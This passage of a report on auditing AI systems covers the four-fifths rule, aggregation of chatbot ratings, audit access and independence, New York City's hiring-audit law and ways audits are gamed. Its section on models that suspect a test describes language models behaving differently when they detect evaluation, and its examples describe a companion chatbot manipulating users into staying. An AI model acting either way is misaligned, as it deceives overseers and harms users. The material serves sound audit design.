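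The guidelines allow exceptions to the 80% threshold. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions have discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. A fairness test that uses only the 80% figure omits these exceptions.

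The fraction started as a rule of thumb for enforcement, but falling below four-fifths legally obliges the employer to produce evidence. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer justifies it, normally with a validity study. The study can show that the procedure predicts performance, covers important parts of the job, or measures a characteristic the job requires. If another procedure would work about equally well with less adverse impact, the employer should use that one.

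The strongest recent criticism concerns the principle more than the number. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) reports a June 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office objects that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 could indeed reach 0.80 by choosing a few applicants for their race while leaving a bad test in place. The office would instead presume that aptitude tests and background checks are relevant to the job.

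Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons the employer can't explain. The worry about pressure is a fair objection to any sharp numerical line, but a presumption that tests are relevant would excuse employers from checking what an auditor most needs to know.

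The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the underlying statute, so applicants and state agencies could still challenge a procedure with unequal effects. An auditor who uses the four-fifths rule should check its current status and state that it is a convention.

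For the companion chatbot, the auditor could copy the rule's structure but not its fraction. If the rate exceeded the limit, the company would have to explain the flagged replies, and the verdict would depend on the explanation.

### Whether a good result can offset a bad one

The EEOC's guidelines also contain a rule for combining results. If the whole hiring process has no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually examine its separate steps. A test that rejects too many women could therefore go unexamined if later interviews favour women, although those interviews do not help the women who failed the test. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let employees challenge a promotion test even though the overall result had favoured their group.

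The AI Ethics Impact Group rejects this kind of offsetting. It regards each indicator in its VCIO model as a necessary condition, so a good result on one cannot compensate for a bad result on another. It contrasts school grades, where a B in one maths test makes up for a D in another, with ratings of water quality, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. Checking a system for bias, for example, is of no use if the company does nothing about what it finds. The group also provides for negotiated limits with a "killer" effect, meaning that a system that breaches one fails outright. For a companion chatbot, one such limit might be a single confirmed case of talking a suicidal user out of seeking help.

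The group acknowledges that minimum requirements give a company little reason to improve beyond the minimum, and suggests adding a plus sign to the grade for systems that do better on some indicators. Minimum requirements also work best with a few reliable indicators, because each additional indicator is another chance to fail a good system by mistake. The group's table for transparency has 12 indicators. If each one wrongly failed a good system 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, a system that deserved to pass all 12 would do so only 54% of the time.

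### Two chatbots, four rules

Suppose an auditor scores two chatbots from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Chatbot A gets 0.9 for non-manipulation, 0.4 for respecting human rhythms and 0.8 for resource use. Chatbot B gets 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Rule | System A | System B | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.67 | A gain on one property makes up for an equal loss on any other |
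| Average with double weight for rhythms | 0.625 | 0.675 | A gain on rhythms makes up for a loss twice as large elsewhere |
| Geometric mean | 0.660 | 0.665 | A loss matters more when the score is already low |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | 0.6 | Only the worst property matters |

The weights in an average determine how much a gain on one indicator can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, the company behind system A could let its chatbot manipulate users somewhat more and keep the same overall score by saving electricity. That is hard to defend, because the manipulated users are not the people who benefit from the savings. Offsetting is easier to accept when the same people gain and lose, as when a user gets fewer messages at night but a few more during the day.

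To calculate a geometric mean of three scores, the auditor multiplies them and takes the cube root. One score of zero makes the result zero. The United Nations Development Programme has used a geometric mean for its Human Development Index since 2010, so that a country cannot fully make up for poor health or schooling with high income. But a gain in one score can still offset a loss in another. If system A's score for rhythms rose from 0.4 to 0.5, its score for non-manipulation could fall from 0.9 to 0.72 without changing the result.

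The lowest-score rule prevents such trades, but it gives no credit for improvements in the higher scores. System A would get 0.4 whether it scored 0.5 or 0.9 for non-manipulation. The rule also treats 0.4 for rhythms as worse than 0.6 for resources, which makes sense only if the two scales are comparable.

#### Checking the result

Auditors also have to choose how to scale each indicator. The chatbot's 25% rate becomes a score of 0.75 if the auditor uses the share of goodbyes it handled well, but 0.58 if the auditor sets zero at the 59% rate of the worst app in the earlier tests. An auditor could therefore change the ranking without changing the weights.

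The standard reference on composite indicators is a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends an uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertainty in the data, scales, weights and formula affects the final score, and a sensitivity analysis, which identifies which of these sources of uncertainty affects the score most.

Of the two chatbots, system A scores 0.2 higher on both manipulation and resources, and 0.3 lower on rhythms. It therefore has the higher weighted average whenever rhythms get less than 40% of the weight, however the auditor divides the rest. Equal weights give rhythms 33%, which is close to that limit. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, system A would have the higher average 64% of the time.

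System B's lead on the geometric mean is even more fragile. It disappears if system A's score for rhythms rises from 0.40 to 0.41, and no test of goodbyes or night messages is that precise. The auditor can report that system A is better on two properties and worse on one, but not that either chatbot is better overall. ImpactBench, whose rankings also shifted with the weights, does not name a best model.

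### One label or a profile

Someone who spends only a few seconds choosing an app can still use a single grade, and buyers at large organisations can filter a catalogue by it. A single grade also limits selective advertising. If an audit reports only separate scores, the company behind system A can advertise its 0.9 for non-manipulation and leave out its 0.4 on another indicator.

A profile gives each property its own result, so it does not conceal a failure. An average of 0.70 does not show that system A does badly on human rhythms. A profile also suits buyers with different needs. Someone who turns off all notifications and never chats at night may sensibly prefer system A, while a parent choosing for a teenager may not.

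The AI Ethics Impact Group's proposed label combines several indicators into a letter grade for each value, which hides some detail, but it gives no overall grade. The group says that the label should not work as a yes/no seal. It also suggests that manufacturers could declare the three lowest grades themselves, while grades from A to D would need an independent assessment. When the group published the proposal in 2020, nobody had tried it in practice.

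For the companion chatbot, a short profile with a limit for each property is the better choice. The auditor should publish the measured rate next to each verdict, since a user learns more from "pleaded after one in four goodbyes" than from a C. If an app store requires a single symbol, the auditor should use the lowest grade and name the property responsible. System A would then show the grade for its 0.4 next to the words "human rhythms".

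## Carrying out the audit when the audited party can adapt

A company that knows what an auditor will measure can change its product before the test without treating anyone better. If the maker of the companion chatbot learned that the auditor counts how often the chatbot pleads after a user says goodbye, it could make the chatbot answer goodbyes politely and plead a minute earlier. The auditor should therefore settle the scope, access and payment before the company sees any test questions.

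### Agreeing the scope

For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners. They study robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change, but their first step suits any property. The auditor writes down a claim that names the system, the behaviour, the limit and the conditions. An invented example for the chatbot is "In the English app released on 1 March, with memory switched on, the chatbot tries to prolong the chat after fewer than 5% of adult users' goodbyes."

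Each part closes a loophole. For example, without the words "with memory switched on", the company could offer new accounts for the audit, where the chatbot has no history with the user to exploit.

The practitioners also added a requirement that the literature had missed, about components that outside suppliers control. The chatbot company rents its model, so the scope has to state whether the audit covers the model developer's work. The survey shows that practitioners consider such requirements relevant, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that meet them reach better conclusions.

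### Getting access

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send messages and read the replies. The public app is best for this because it includes the company's instructions, memory and notifications. A programming interface, which lets the auditor's software send messages directly, makes thousands of conversations practical but may reach only the model without these additions. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters and intermediate calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the company's own test results, and usage logs belong here too.

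The chatbot company can't grant white-box access to a model it rents. For an audit of manipulation, the company's records of any experiments on customers would probably be more useful anyway.

| Property | What an outsider can measure | What requires internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Non-manipulation | How often the chatbot uses manipulative tactics in test conversations | How often it does so with customers, and whether they stay or pay as a result |
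| Human rhythms | Replies to goodbyes, and the times at which notifications reach test accounts | Session lengths, night use and the timing of all notifications |
| Resource use | The length of replies, and the energy use of a similar open model | The energy, water and carbon of the actual service |

An outsider can therefore audit much of non-manipulation and part of human rhythms, but can only estimate resource use unless the developer shares its meter readings. If a company refuses access to its logs, the auditor can still assess how its system responds when users say goodbye, but should report the refusal and leave the other entries blank.

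### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Mökander argues that an auditor's operational independence makes the evaluation more objective and professional. That independence is easily compromised when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire them the next year.

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared two arrangements for pollution audits. Under the usual one, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Under the other, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Auditors under the second arrangement reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

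No central fund exists for chatbot audits. The company can instead pay for the audit and let someone who wants an accurate result, such as a health insurer that may offer the app to its members, choose the auditor. The contract should fix the fee in advance and give the auditor the right to publish the results, whatever they are.

### A voluntary audit at AstraZeneca

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published five principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020. A year later it hired a professional services firm to audit how far it followed them. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company for 12 months, joined the audit meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A confidentiality agreement keeps the audit firm anonymous, so outsiders have little to check the account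 against.

The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then a selection of AI projects. They relied on interviews and documents and ran no technical tests. This puzzled some employees, one of whom asked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

The scope was hard to agree on because employees disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden methods they had used for years. AstraZeneca settled for a list of examples. The rules don't cover an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis, but they do cover an automated test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial. The list helps a manager classify a single system, but it doesn't produce an inventory of all systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects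 for close review. This arrangement would have made it easy to hide a project, though nothing in the study suggests that anyone did.

Outside suppliers caused another gap. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what training data these suppliers had used, and one employee had tried and failed to obtain it. Mökander and Floridi warn that companies may outsource their riskiest projects if the rules apply only to systems built in-house. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process.

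The size of the organisation was also an obstacle. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while sales staff tended to think of financial and contractual risks. The company spent over six months writing its principles and another year spreading them, but staff in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year, although Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch". A small chatbot company could hardly spare that much staff time. The approaching audit helpfully prompted managers to begin discussing the principles with their teams, but several interviewees worried that preparing for it was becoming an end in itself.

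Mökander and Floridi conclude that an audit of this kind can verify claims about how a company manages quality but cannot establish what self-learning systems do to people over time. They studied the difficulties of auditing and did not measure whether any AI system behaved better after being audited.

### An indicator written into law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

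impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the impact ratio with 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the four-fifths threshold in federal guidelines, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

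For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43, but the published audit would still show an impact ratio of 1.

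*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, points out that the law also doesn't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The paper adds that an audit may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the choice.

#### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of less qualified staff.

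The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers using identical software could reach different answers. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

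Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing them can supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's penalty of up to $1,500 a day. One employer removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website, although the researchers couldn't establish why.

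Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study because one audit contains many ratios, but it suggests that counting individual ratios understates the problem.

Their main worry is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex and were all women. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all of them advanced, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because it assigns all the missing applicants to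 one group at a time. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

#### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

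Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had received very few complaints. Because the hotline lost most of the test calls, the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A bill that Hoodline (2026) reported in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25*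 (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit duty.

Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices rather than bias audits. Washington Legal Foundation explains that Connecticut courts may consider an employer's voluntary anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, which New York's law partly takes away by requiring them to publish the results.

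### Ways to game a measurement

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People who depend on a number find ways to improve it, and the easiest way often doesn't change the property the number is meant to measure.

An audited company can adapt by training its system on the test. Suppose the auditor publishes 200 scripted goodbyes, and the company trains its chatbot to answer them politely. The chatbot then pleads with the user to stay in 2% of replies to the published phrases, down from 25%, but still does so in 22% of replies to new ones such as "my mum's ringing, gotta run" (invented figures). A company can also train on the test unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, where published tests also end up.

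An audited party can also choose a flattering metric or boundary. A developer can quote the energy use of its AI chips alone, and an employer can report how often applicants from each group score above the median even though it interviews only the top tenth. The audited party may also have some choice over the data. Local Law 144 allows invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used applicant scores from a random number generator, which favour no group even if the real tool does.

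Companies can also publish only their good results. Suppose a chatbot pleads with users to stay after 25% of goodbyes, and the company commissions five separate tests of 100 goodbyes each. The lowest of the five results will be about 20% on average, purely by chance. If the company publishes only that result, its report can accurately describe the test and still understate the true rate by about five points.

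A company may respond to an audit by making a real improvement or by gaming the measure. If it removes the instruction that made its chatbot plead, the audit has worked. The auditor can tell improvement from gaming by measuring something related that the company didn't expect, such as the chatbot's reply to a user who asks to delete an account, because a real improvement should show up there too.

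### Models that suspect a test

The model itself may also behave differently when it is being tested. Language models sometimes write, in a reply or in their reasoning, that the conversation may be a test.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, the absence of manipulation in the test is weaker evidence that it won't manipulate in use, because that inference assumes the model treats both situations alike. The suspicion alone does not show that the model behaved better because of it.

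An audit's result can depend heavily on the assumption that the model treats tests like real use. Suppose an auditor finds no manipulation in 400 test conversations. If the assumption holds, this rules out a manipulation rate above about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 90% of the conversations (an invented figure) and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 40 conversations then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that limit assumes that the 40 are typical of real use and that the model mentioned a test whenever it suspected one.

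The auditor can still report that the chatbot did not manipulate anyone under test conditions, but needs evidence from conversations with customers to claim that it doesn't manipulate them. A bad result is more reliable, since there are few innocent explanations for a model pleading with users even when it detects signs of a test. It isn't conclusive, though, because the model might treat the user as fictional and respond in ways it would not respond to a real person.

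When a model classifies conversations as likely tests, this distorts the audit result only if the rate differs between tests and real use. An auditor with access to logs can compare how often the chatbot pleads in scripted and real conversations of the same kind. If the scripted rate is much lower, the company shouldn't advertise that rate.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Keeping the test items unpublished prevents the company from training on them. But outsiders then can't inspect the questions or repeat the audit, and must trust the auditor to have written fair ones. The items may also not stay secret, because every message to the app ends up in the company's logs, and the company could collect them after one use. The auditor then has to write new ones, which makes it harder to compare one year's result with the next. A reasonable compromise is to publish the labelling guide and some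 retired items, and to reuse a small secret set through a channel that the company doesn't log.

Sampling real conversations avoids the artificiality of tests and most of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. The auditor should draw the sample, since a company that picks its own transcripts will pick good ones. To check that the log is complete, the auditor can hold conversations from ordinary accounts and later look for them in the log. If these accounts had produced 15 conversations in which the chatbot pleaded, and the company had deleted a fifth of all such conversations, the chance that all 15 would still be in the log is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%.

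This method intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who told a chatbot about a debt or a dead husband didn't expect an auditor to read it, and removing names may not help when the story itself identifies the person. The company can ask for consent, but users who agree may have less troubling conversations than those who refuse. The auditor can also work on the company's machines and take away only the counts, or read fewer conversations. Reading 100 conversations instead of 400 would double the margin of error, from about three percentage points to six at a rate of around 10%. For most verdicts on a companion chatbot, the extra precision doesn't justify intruding on the privacy of another 300 people.

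Unannounced checks prevent the company from preparing a special version for the audit. The Comptroller's test calls worked this way, and they revealed a fault that a count of complaints could not have shown. For the chatbot, the auditor would open ordinary accounts on random dates and pay the normal subscription. The company has to agree to such checks in advance, since its terms of use may forbid them, and it can't explain an odd result on the spot. The accounts also need time to build up a history that resembles a real user's.

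Even with these measures, a company can still hide a bad result. To make a missing report visible, the auditor can announce each audit in a public register before it starts. Some companies will then decline to be audited, which is a serious drawback when audits are voluntary.

### The report and its expiry

Readers need to know exactly what the auditor tested. In 86% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool. They could not find the job it was for in 62%, or the auditor's name in 3.4%. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a ratio had changed from one year to the next because the tool had changed. After finding that some new audits had replaced earlier ones at the same web address, they recommended a standard format with a version number, a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old reports.

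For the companion chatbot, one entry in such a report might look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot tries to prolong the chat after fewer than 5% of goodbyes |
| System | App version 4.2, with the model version supplied on 1 March and the company's own instructions |
| Access | Ordinary accounts and one month's log of 1,000 sessions |
| Choice and payment | A health insurer chose the auditor, and the company paid |
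| Result | 45 of 180 goodbyes (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 31%), so the claim is false |
| Missing data | Conversations of users who refused consent |
| Other tests run | Notifications and account deletion, with results in full |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, memory or notifications, and 12 months at the latest |

Local Law 144 sets the timing of audits by date alone. Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the city council that employers may not use a tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. A fixed deadline is easy to enforce, though Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. For a chatbot, a yearly deadline is not enough by itself, because the developer may replace the model several times in that period. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence can become outdated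 when the model, the data or the conditions of use change. Figures for energy use can become outdated just as quickly, as Google's 33-fold reduction within a year shows.

A full audit after every update would be too expensive, but a short test can show whether one is necessary. Suppose a later version of the chatbot pleads after 5% of goodbyes. After each update, the auditor repeats 100 goodbyes and orders a full audit if the chatbot pleads after ten or more. An unchanged chatbot would trigger a full audit about 3% of the time. The test would almost certainly catch a rise to 20%, but it would miss a rise to 8% about 70% of the time. The auditor can therefore use the short test to extend a result through minor updates, within the 12-month limit, as long as the report states how large a change the test could have missed. The auditor also needs to know about each update, so the company's contract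 with the developer should require notice before the model changes.
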